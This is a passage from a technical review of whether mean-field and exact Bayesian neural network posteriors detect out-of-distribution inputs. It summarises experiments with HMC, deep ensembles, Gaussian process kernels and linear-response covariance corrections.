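More generally, when the hidden layers compute features φᵢ(x) and only the output weights are uncertain, the variance is Σvᵢφᵢ(x)², where vᵢ is the variance of the i-th output weight. Two images that look alike to a linear model can have very different features. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training image, the data provide no information about its output weight, which keeps its prior variance. An unfamiliar image that activates the unit will have a high predictive variance, which the approximation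 can represent without correlations between weights.

But training doesn't guarantee useful features. If the data never vary along (1, −1), the network can fit them without computing the difference between the inputs. If it keeps only the sum, any input in the unobserved direction has a feature value of zero, so its predictive variance is also zero. It would rank as more familiar than any training input. An exact posterior over the output weights would also give zero variance, because it would use the same features.

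Small regression tests suggest that learned features do not reliably solve the problem. In the two-cluster experiment of Foong and colleagues, mean-field inference was far too confident between the clusters but not at them, which is the unequal shrinkage that harms detection. *Out-of-distribution detection for regression tasks* (2020) reports a similar failure on a synthetic problem with two patches of training data, where neither mean-field inference nor MC dropout reproduced the uncertainty of the HMC reference. A deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and uses their disagreement as uncertainty, also had trouble producing higher uncertainty between the patches.

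### Image classifiers with HMC as the reference

Izmailov and colleagues tested detection with their HMC samples from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other classes, and SVHN, which contains cropped photographs of house numbers. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" when they resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 does, and "far" when they clearly differ, as SVHN does. They used the averaged probability of the predicted class as the detection score.

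| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (near) | AUROC, SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors that use a single network. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training classes. Both methods were much better than HMC on the house numbers, where HMC beat a deep ensemble by only 0.03.

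The comparison does not include a mean-field network, so it cannot show how much the mean-field assumption harms detection. Izmailov and colleagues did compare a mean-field network's predictions with HMC's on CIFAR-10 itself. In the next table, agreement is the share of images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. The HMC row compares one HMC run with the other two. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and similar damage.

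| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Mean-field inference came closer to HMC than a single network did, but not as close as the ensemble or any of the four sampling methods in the comparison that took less computation than HMC. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against judging true Bayesian neural networks by how mean-field ones perform.

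On ordinary test images, the mean-field network was more confident than HMC, whereas in linear regression the mean-field approximation has too much variance on familiar inputs. The contrast may arise because Izmailov and colleagues started the mean-field distribution at the weights of an ordinarily trained network, with a small variance, and because such a Gaussian covers only one region of the posterior. The HMC samples covered much more varied solutions. For certain familiar test images, some samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and others near 0. The exact posterior can therefore be quite uncertain about familiar images too, which makes unfamiliar images harder to distinguish by their uncertainty.

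### Corrupted images are a different test

A classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a cat, with calibrated confidence, whereas a detector should flag an image that belongs to none of the classes. A classifier can be well calibrated but poor at detection, or the reverse. If it gave every image a confidence equal to its average accuracy on familiar images, it would be calibrated on those images but have an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting unfamiliar ones. If it gave every familiar image a confidence of 99.9% and every unfamiliar one 99%, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be far too confident about images that belong to none of its classes.

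Izmailov and colleagues followed the set-up of a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, with 16 types of corruption at up to five intensities. The mean-field network was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than HMC on the corrupted images, and it chose a different class from HMC on a quarter of them. The methods that best approximated the exact posterior were generally less robust. The exact posterior itself performs poorly on these images, so a good result for a mean-field network on corrupted data does not show that it has approximated the posterior well.

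### Detection with few training images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) gives more direct evidence about mean-field networks. It compares two versions of a small network trained on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 images of handwritten digits. One has a mean-field Gaussian over its weights and averages its predictions over 500 weight samples, and the other is an ordinary network. The unfamiliar images show clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over these four datasets.

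| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, mean-field | AUROC, ordinary network's entropy | AUROC, mean-field predictive entropy | AUROC, mean-field mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With 500 training images, the ordinary network's AUROC on the 50 alphabets was 0.15, so it was usually more confident about an unfamiliar character than about a digit. The mean-field network scored 0.99 with predictive entropy. It may have done better partly because it was a better classifier, but with 5,000 images the two networks were almost equally accurate and their AUROCs still differed by 0.16.

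These results show that a mean-field posterior can be much better than no posterior. Raina and Schmah did not test HMC or an ensemble, so the results do not show how much a more accurate posterior would add. The researchers also multiplied the KL term of the ELBO by 0.1, which normally makes q narrower than it would be under the standard objective. If the extra narrowness harmed detection, the harm was small compared with the benefit of averaging.

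The same authors got quite different results on CIFAR-10. They used 5,000 training images, a larger network and a Gaussian prior built from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The ordinary network also started from ImageNet weights. Averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, the AUROC was 0.90 for the ordinary network's entropy, 0.91 for the mean-field predictive entropy and only 0.69 for mutual information.

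| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network's entropy | Mean-field predictive entropy | Mean-field mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| SVHN | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Textures | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

On the texture images, disagreement between weight samples was barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the averaged prediction separated them almost perfectly from familiar images. Predictive entropy can remain informative even if the approximate posterior q has almost no spread, so errors in the variance affect mutual information, which measures the disagreement between samples, most.

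Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result to the Gaussian prior because mutual information did well on the digits, where the prior was a mixture of two Gaussians. But the experiments also differed in the data, the network and the use of pretrained weights, so the cause is unclear.

### How much does the spread add?

The cleanest way to measure what a posterior's spread contributes is to compare results from the full distribution with results from its mean weights alone. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) includes this comparison for IVON, the mean-field optimiser that Odgers and colleagues used on their sine-shaped curve.

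| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Mean weights only | Full mean-field distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.842 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.718 | 0.739 |

The spread raised the AUROC by about 0.02 in both cases. The margins of error overlap for SVHN but not for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs from ImageNet. On SVHN, MC dropout scored 0.844 and a Laplace approximation 0.859, so the mean-field method was level with the best of these alternatives. HMC's score on the same pair of datasets was not much higher, at 0.881, but Izmailov and colleagues used their own network and training procedure, so the comparison is rough.

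Raina and Schmah's best detectors also made little use of the spread across weight samples. On CIFAR-10, their best score averaged each class's logits (raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities) over the 500 weight samples and took the largest average. This discards all information about how much the samples disagreed, yet the score had an average AUROC of 0.93. On the digits, the best score compared an image's average logits with those of the training images. Narrowing q would change these scores only slightly, so a mean-field network that does well on them may still have very inaccurate variances.

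### Recent benchmarks

Most of these tests use small images, but Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, including a mean-field network, all with the same base architecture. For near detection they used SSB-hard and NINCO, two datasets designed to be difficult to tell from ImageNet. For far detection they used textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. A deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat a single network on the far images, but the single network was highly competitive at rejecting familiar images that it was likely to misclassify. How well a method predicts its own mistakes on familiar images therefore doesn't show how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

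In this benchmark, Hofman and colleagues centred the mean-field network's prior and starting distribution on pretrained weights, and gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.05 under the prior and 0.001 at the start of training. Because the starting distribution is fifty times narrower than the prior, the final spread may depend on the length of training and the step size as well as on the objective. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *VIKING* that Bayesian methods in large networks have in practice suffered from unstable training, weak predictions and poor calibration. A mean-field network may therefore score badly in a benchmark because optimisation failed, not because it leaves out correlations between weights.

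*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tests the detection of unfamiliar inputs in brain–computer interfaces that recognise which movement a person is imagining. MC dropout had the highest median AUROC on two of three datasets (0.60 and 0.74) and deep ensembles had the highest on the third (0.69), though all three scores were modest. On one dataset, the Bayesian methods detected unfamiliar signals better where they also classified familiar ones better. This suggests that the quality of the learned features limited detection at least as much as how the methods represented uncertainty.

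*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tests whether giving each ensemble member its own approximate posterior improves the ensemble. In small ensembles, this improved both the detection AUROC and the predictions on familiar data. With 10 or 20 members, it still improved the AUROC but made the familiar predictions worse. The best inference method for detection varied with the dataset and the model. On QM9, a dataset of molecules, adding a distribution around each member was less effective than averaging the weights that each member visited during training. Because extra uncertainty about the weights can improve detection while harming prediction, a higher AUROC alone is weak evidence that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior.

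### Does a good score show a good posterior?

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that detection is a choice between two distributions of inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on such choices, the best possible score is the ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

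No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs than this ratio at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the model, so it differs from uncertainty about the prediction. Suppose we fitted the line to a million observations spread evenly over x = 1, 2 and 3. The exact variance of the line's height at x = 10 would be about 0.0001, because the data would determine the line almost perfectly, even though x = 10 would be as unlike the training inputs as before.

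Paplhám and colleagues instead evaluate epistemic uncertainty by how well it predicts regret. Regret at an input is how much the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. For an exact Bayesian model, the mutual information at an input equals the expected regret when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them for CIFAR-10 from about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images.

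They then ranked fourteen methods by regret and by detection, using the same trained networks for both. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10 | APPA-REAL (ages of faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Regret and near detection | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Regret and far detection | 0.04 | 0.47 |
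| Near and far detection | 0.92 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the methods that detected unfamiliar images best were hardly more likely than others to identify the images on which they had most to learn. Random variation doesn't explain this, because the results of two training runs were highly correlated. The two abilities were more closely related on APPA-REAL, and somewhat more closely related on CIFAR-10 with other losses, where the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. The methods that were good at detecting near unfamiliar images were mostly good at detecting far ones too, so testing on both kinds does little to correct the mismatch.

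Regret is also an imperfect measure of posterior quality. Paplhám and colleagues compute it relative to the human labels, so it includes errors from a poor choice of model and from incomplete training. Even an exact posterior could predict regret badly if the model is poor.

Testing whether the mean-field shortfall itself harms detection in a large network would require comparing mean-field inference with HMC under the same prior and architecture. The test would compute the mutual information for every familiar and unfamiliar image under both methods, then check whether they rank the images in the same order. Izmailov and colleagues published their HMC samples, so the more computationally demanding half of this experiment is already done for CIFAR-10.

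## Would the exact posterior detect unfamiliar inputs?

The exact posterior would not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs. Bayes' rule determines how plausible each parameter setting is given the data, but it does not guarantee that the plausible settings will disagree about inputs unlike the training data. Whether they disagree depends on the prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior on the weights determine together. An exact posterior can therefore be confident about an unfamiliar input, and a detector that uses a mean-field approximation can fail for reasons unrelated to the approximation.

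### When the data leave nothing to doubt

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, imagine a model class with only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g, at inputs in a limited range. Once the data rule out h, the posterior has no uncertainty left, inside that range or outside it.

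For example, suppose g and h start out equally probable, the noise has variance 1, and h is exactly 1 higher than g everywhere. Each observation lowers the log-odds of h by one half on average, so after 20 observations h typically has a probability of about 0.00005. The predictive variance is then about 0.00005 at every input, so a detector based on it has an AUROC of 0.5.

The detector would work if the gap between g and h widened away from the data, because the variance would be larger there. If the gap narrowed, unfamiliar inputs would look more familiar than the training data. The observations contain no information about which case holds, because the choice of g and h determines the gap. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but D'Angelo and Henning doubt that this flexibility alone guarantees that the functions will disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

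### Why the RBF kernel works

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel does become uncertain away from its data, because its variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie. D'Angelo and Henning derive this by rewriting the variance as a sum over the training inputs:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

The first term is the constant. The second adds up bumps that are centred on the training inputs and fade with distance. A kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating a probability density from samples, adds up similar bumps.

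The variance only loosely resembles a constant minus a density, because the weights βᵢ depend on the new input and on all the training inputs. The weights can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning describe them as never negative. With noise-free observations at 0 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the weights for a new input at 2 are −0.37 and 0.83. The variance still rises with distance from the data.

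### Why ReLU networks differ

For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single input, with both variance settings of the prior equal to 1, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=1+\frac{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{1+xx'}{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}$$

Setting x′ = x gives a prior variance of 1.5 + x²/2, which grows with distance from the origin. The table compares this kernel with an RBF kernel of length scale 1 after one observation at x = 4 with noise variance 1.

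| Input | RBF, prior variance | RBF, posterior variance | ReLU, prior variance | ReLU, posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (observed) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.50 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51.50 | 7.45 |
| −4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 9.38 |

The exact posterior of the ReLU network is more certain at x = 2, where it has no data, than at the observation. Its variance is high at x = 10 and x = −4, so a detector would catch those inputs. Ranking inputs by variance fails near the origin, where the prior variance was already low.

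The ReLU kernel also does not measure how close two inputs are. The covariance between the function's values at 4 and at 10 is 21.5, more than twice the variance at 4. An observation can therefore greatly reduce uncertainty about distant inputs, so the comparison with a density estimate does not hold.

D'Angelo and Henning found the same contrast in two dimensions. They drew 20 training points from two clusters and computed exact posteriors for several infinitely wide networks. All of the networks solved the task, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly, and the ReLU networks' uncertainty did not follow the data. When the training points lay on two concentric rings, the ReLU networks were not clearly uncertain in the empty centre or between the rings. In experiments by Foong and colleagues, however, the exact posterior of a ReLU network was less certain between two clusters,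 so uncertainty in the gaps appears for some arrangements of data and not for others.

HMC gave similar patterns for networks of moderate width, so the idealised limit did not create the problem. The prior on the weights also mattered. D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC on a one-dimensional regression with two priors, one whose variance shrinks as the layers widen and one whose variance does not. Both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

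### A shirt that looks more familiar than a digit

For a test on images, D'Angelo and Henning split a dataset of handwritten digits into five tasks with two digits each, such as telling 0 from 1. They trained on 1,000 images per task and used −1 and 1 as labels, which makes exact Gaussian process regression possible. The unfamiliar images were either the other digits or pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

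With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the most uncertain familiar digit had a much higher variance than the least uncertain clothing image. A search for the lowest variance on planes through the space of images found images that barely resembled digits.

These are extreme cases, and almost any detector with an AUROC below 1 gets some pairs like these wrong. The averages over the five tasks give a different impression.

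| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing at least as well as the RBF kernel did, and the other digits about as well, although there is no theoretical reason to expect good detection from it. D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's results to its use of ordinary distance between images. Pixel by pixel, some clothing images are closer to the training digits than some test digits are. A short length scale therefore leaves some test digits outside the region of low variance, while a long one brings some clothing inside it.

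The experiment supports the claim that exact inference does not guarantee detection. An exact ReLU posterior separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, so the experiment does not show that exact posteriors usually detect badly. It also shows that the density argument, though convincing in two dimensions, does not predict which kernel will do best on images.

### Generalising well and staying uncertain

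A prior that improves predictions can make a model worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel, to 35 noisy points from a sine wave between 0 and 12.5, about two full periods. Under the periodic kernel, the function repeats exactly, so an observation at one input is just as informative about every input a whole number of periods away.

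The periodic model predicted better on held-out data, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, although the margins of error overlap. Its log evidence was −23.5 against −27.6, so the observed data are about 60 times as probable under the periodic prior. But its uncertainty does not grow away from the data. Its prediction at x = 100 would be justifiably as confident as its prediction at the matching point of the observed range.

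Theory suggests that the conflict is general. D'Angelo and Henning use a bound on test error that becomes tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior, which favours a prior concentrated on a few suitable functions. But functions sampled from the posterior will disagree far from the data only if the prior is spread over many functions that fit the data equally well.

### Directions that never vary in training

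The exact posterior does stay uncertain about one kind of unfamiliar input. In images of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edges are always black, so a first-layer weight attached to one of them is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the likelihood. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its exact posterior equals its prior, however many training images there are. The result extends to any fixed linear relation that all the training images satisfy, such as two pixels that are always equal.

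If a test image breaks the relation, the network multiplies the new signal by random weights. Ordinary training avoids this because it finds a single setting of the weights, roughly the one with the highest posterior density (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, setting). The usual penalty on large weights pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the new signal.

As an example, take a model that outputs x₁ + wx₂, where w is the only uncertain weight and has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In all the training data, x₂ was zero. A second version of the model passes the same sum through a ReLU unit. The table gives the exact posterior's predictions at x₁ = 1 for several values of x₂.

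| x₂ | Linear, mean | Linear, variance | ReLU, mean | ReLU, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.76 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 4.51 | 38.16 |

The MAP setting is w = 0, which predicts 1 in every row. In the linear model, the Bayesian average also predicts 1, and its variance grows, correctly indicating that x₂ has changed. In the ReLU model the variance also grows, but the average prediction moves away from 1. The problem is worse in a deep classifier. Izmailov and colleagues show that when the new signal is strong enough, a sampled network's predicted class usually depends on its random weights and not on the rest of the image.

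This lowers accuracy in practice. HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but 25 points less accurate on the most heavily pixelated ones (44% against 69%). Izmailov and colleagues also compared three methods on digits, using a small fully connected network.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
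| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The mean-field network was more robust than HMC because it approximated the posterior badly. When a relation involves several pixels, a distribution with independent weights cannot keep the prior's variance along the unobserved direction. In the two-weight example, the exact variance in that direction is 1.00 and the mean-field variance is 0.18. The smaller variance adds less noise to the prediction, but it also gives a weaker warning that the input is unfamiliar. For a single pixel that is always black, mean-field inference can match the prior exactly, so it has the same weakness as HMC.

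Very small training sets leave many directions unseen. With 50 training images, HMC classified 53.4% of digits correctly and the MAP network 66.4%, but with 1,000 images the two were equally accurate.

The mechanism helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if they differ from the training data in directions in which that data did not vary. Random noise differs in such directions because it disturbs every pixel. A photograph of a new kind of animal may not, since it can consist of the same colours, edges and textures as the training images.

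### Can a better prior restore the link?

Some architectures do behave like the RBF kernel. An infinitely wide network with cosine activations has a kernel made of two exponential terms. One depends on the distance between the inputs, and the other quickly becomes negligible away from the origin. In the two-cluster problem, D'Angelo and Henning found that this network's uncertainty looked just like the RBF kernel's. A network whose units respond to distance from a centre gave a similar result, except that its uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plane.

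This is good evidence that a suitable design can restore the link on small problems. On the digit tasks, though, the cosine network's AUROC for clothing was 0.973 to 0.993, depending on its settings, compared with 0.995 for ReLU.

Another approach chooses the prior on the weights so that the network approximates a given Gaussian process. The available methods match the process only on a region that the user specifies. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a network 3,000 units wide whose random functions resemble the target process inside the region but not outside it. Since nobody knows in advance where unfamiliar inputs will lie, the prior may be wrong for the inputs a detector needs to flag.

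To improve accuracy on corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance along directions in which the training images hardly vary. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, this raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little against changes in brightness, for which they designed a separate prior. They measured accuracy and calibration, not detection, and the smaller prior variance should weaken the signal that an input is unfamiliar. If the prior variance of w in the example above were 0.01 instead of 1, the linear model's variance at x₂ = 3 would fall from 9 to 0.09.

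Some failures are still due to the variational approximation, because the exact posterior is known to do better with the same model and prior. The exact posterior ranked the inputs −1, −2 and −3 correctly for the line through three points, and the reference posterior of Foong and colleagues was uncertain between clusters. Mean-field inference failed in both cases.

D'Angelo and Henning conclude that a detection score is evidence of an approximation's quality only if the exact posterior performs well on the same test. HMC's modest advantage over a deep ensemble on photographs gives little reason to assume that it does. They suggest a complementary test that draws inputs from the regions where a model is most certain and checks whether they look like the training data. A model trained on digits can pass ordinary detection benchmarks and fail this test, because no collection of unfamiliar datasets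 covers everything that is not a digit.

### What happens with more data and larger models?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and reject model uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, and they argue that this is a different question from whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A network that has learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks.

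Some researchers argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the dataset grows. More familiar data narrows the posterior, so the plausible models come to agree, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a final layer on fixed image features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. Detection got worse as they added training images, and approached the performance of a single MAP network.

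The argument is strongest when the data eventually determine every parameter, as they do for a straight line. Even then, falling variance need not harm the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. A line fitted to a million points at x = 1, 2 and 3 still gives less certain predictions at x = 10 than at x = 2. In this case, however, averaging a classifier's predictions over the posterior eventually stops changing its confidence. The argument fails for weights that the data never constrain. For example, weights on pixels that are always black in the training data keep their prior variance however much data is added. The posterior of a very flexible model may also stay uncertain outside the range of the data.

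Li and colleagues also found that ImageNet photographs showing several labelled objects had high uncertainty despite being familiar. Common confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a weakness of scores that include aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information excludes aleatoric uncertainty, but it would still miss the dog labelled as a truck if every plausible model made the same mistake.

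Larger networks may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and combined them into groups, treating each group's average as one larger model. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank, and the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar fell slowly. Larger groups also left fewer groups to compare, down to two, so noisier estimates of disagreement may explain part of the fall.

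Kirsch suspects that a wide network averages over many internal parts in the same way. In ensembles of ten networks trained on digits, wider networks disagreed less on every dataset tested, as measured by mutual information, but their AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly. These experiments tested ensembles, not the exact posterior, which for an infinitely wide network generally keeps some variance away from the training data.

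Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared measures of uncertainty derived from different loss functions and found that mutual information detected unfamiliar inputs best. One of the other measures, based on whether predictions are right or wrong, is zero whenever all the models choose the same class, even if one is 99% sure and another 60%. They compared scores computed from the same collection of models, so their result does not contradict the claim that all such scores have a common limit. *Not Just How Much, But Where* presents its detection results only as comparisons within one posterior, and warns that ReLU classifiers can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

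Some research on large language models still relies on the assumption that D'Angelo and Henning questioned. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as strongly correlated with unfamiliar inputs and with questions that lead models to make things up. It describes this uncertainty as hard to estimate, partly because existing methods run the same large model many times, and proposes using smaller models instead. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that uncertainty about the parameters is too narrow a target. For example, a user's request may be ambiguous, and even an exact posterior over the parameters would not reveal what the user meant.

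### What counts as out-of-distribution?

Part of the disagreement is about what "out-of-distribution" means. D'Angelo and Henning define it by the density of the training inputs, and *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) relies on the same idea when it treats epistemic uncertainty as roughly inversely proportional to that density. *Are all outliers alike?* (2021) also counts inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty as out-of-distribution, so an ambiguous digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 could count as unfamiliar. D'Angelo and Henning want a detector to ignore aleatoric uncertainty to avoid this.

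Density is a poor measure of familiarity in high dimensions. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with 1,000 independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the origin, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. Judged by density, the origin would still be the most familiar input, and any threshold that accepted some inputs would accept it. D'Angelo and Henning note that one alternative, based on which inputs are typical, applies naturally to sets of inputs rather than single ones.

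Knowing the training density exactly does not determine which inputs to flag. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging inputs with low density under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging large values gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger. Choosing the better rule requires knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs.

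Li and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the input changes but its correct label stays the same, as when a photograph becomes noisy or handwriting is replaced by print. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. They argue that a model should usually classify covariate-shifted inputs correctly instead of flagging them.

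Whether the exact posterior handles noisy digits well depends on what counts as unfamiliar. Its uncertainty rises when noise brightens pixels that are normally black, as it should in a detector of unusual inputs. But a person can still read the digit, and Izmailov and colleagues consider it a failure when a model is very uncertain about a clearly recognisable image.

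## Which methods recover the missing uncertainty, and at what cost?

When the posterior is Gaussian, three methods recover the exact uncertainty: a correction called linear response, a variational family with a full covariance matrix, and a Laplace approximation that keeps all correlations. All three need much more computation and memory as the number of weights grows. For large networks, researchers therefore restrict the covariance, treat only some of the weights as uncertain, train several networks, or detect unfamiliar inputs with a score that doesn't require a posterior.

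### Correcting a mean-field fit afterwards

Linear response relies on the means of a mean-field fit, which are often accurate even when its variances are not. Suppose we multiply the posterior density by exp(t·w₁) for a small t and rescale it to sum to one. This shifts the distribution towards larger values of w₁, and the means of the other parameters move too. The rate at which each mean moves is a posterior covariance:

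$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w_j]\Big|_{t=0}=\operatorname{Cov}(w_1,w_j)$$

A mean-field distribution cannot represent this covariance, but its means still move when we fit it to the shifted posterior. In the two-weight example, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes in the two means per unit of t. The mean-field solution satisfies

$$\delta_1=\frac{1-4.5\,\delta_2}{5.5},\qquad \delta_2=-\frac{4.5\,\delta_1}{5.5}$$

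With δ₂ starting at 0, the first update gives δ₁ = 0.18, the mean-field variance. The next two updates give δ₂ = −0.15 and δ₁ = 0.30. With further updates, δ₁ converges to 0.55, the exact variance, and δ₂ converges to −0.45, the exact covariance. The mean-field variance is thus the response of w₁ with w₂ held fixed, and the exact variance is its response once w₂ has adjusted.

No refitting is necessary in practice. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, give a formula for the covariance of any quantity g(w):

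$$\operatorname{Cov}^{\mathrm{LR}}(g)=g_\eta\,H^{-1}g_\eta^{\top}$$

Here η stands for the means and variances that define q, H is the matrix of second derivatives of KL(q||p) with respect to η at the optimum, and g_η is the derivative of the average of g under q. For a Gaussian posterior, the block of H for the means is the precision matrix Λ, so the correction inverts all of Λ, whereas the mean-field approximation inverts only its diagonal entries.

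Giordano and colleagues tested the formula on 61,895 clicks on online advertisements. The model predicts whether a click leads to a purchase or similar action, using five features and a separate effect for each of 5,000 advertisers. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the group of sampling methods that includes HMC, as the reference.

| Computation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Most probable parameter setting only | 12 |
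| Mean-field fit | 57 |
| Mean-field fit, corrected for the five features | 104 |
| Mean-field fit, corrected for features and advertisers | 553 |
| MCMC | 21,066 |

The corrected uncertainties closely matched those from MCMC and took about a fortieth of the computing time. That time includes the correction, which took much longer than the fit itself. The correction was feasible because H, which has about 10,000 rows, consists mostly of zeros. H is sparse because the effect of one advertiser interacts with that of another only through the shared parameters. The weights of a neural network don't have this structure.

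The correction is accurate only when the variational means are accurate. On four standard statistical models, it was about five times faster than MCMC and the most accurate of the approximations, but Giordano and colleagues had left out models whose variational means were very inaccurate. In a model of animal populations, some means were somewhat inaccurate, and so were some of the corrected standard deviations. *Fast Variational Bayes for Large Spatial Data* (2025) applies the correction to regression coefficients and spatial effects but not to the noise variance, because mean-field estimates of the noise variance are biased.

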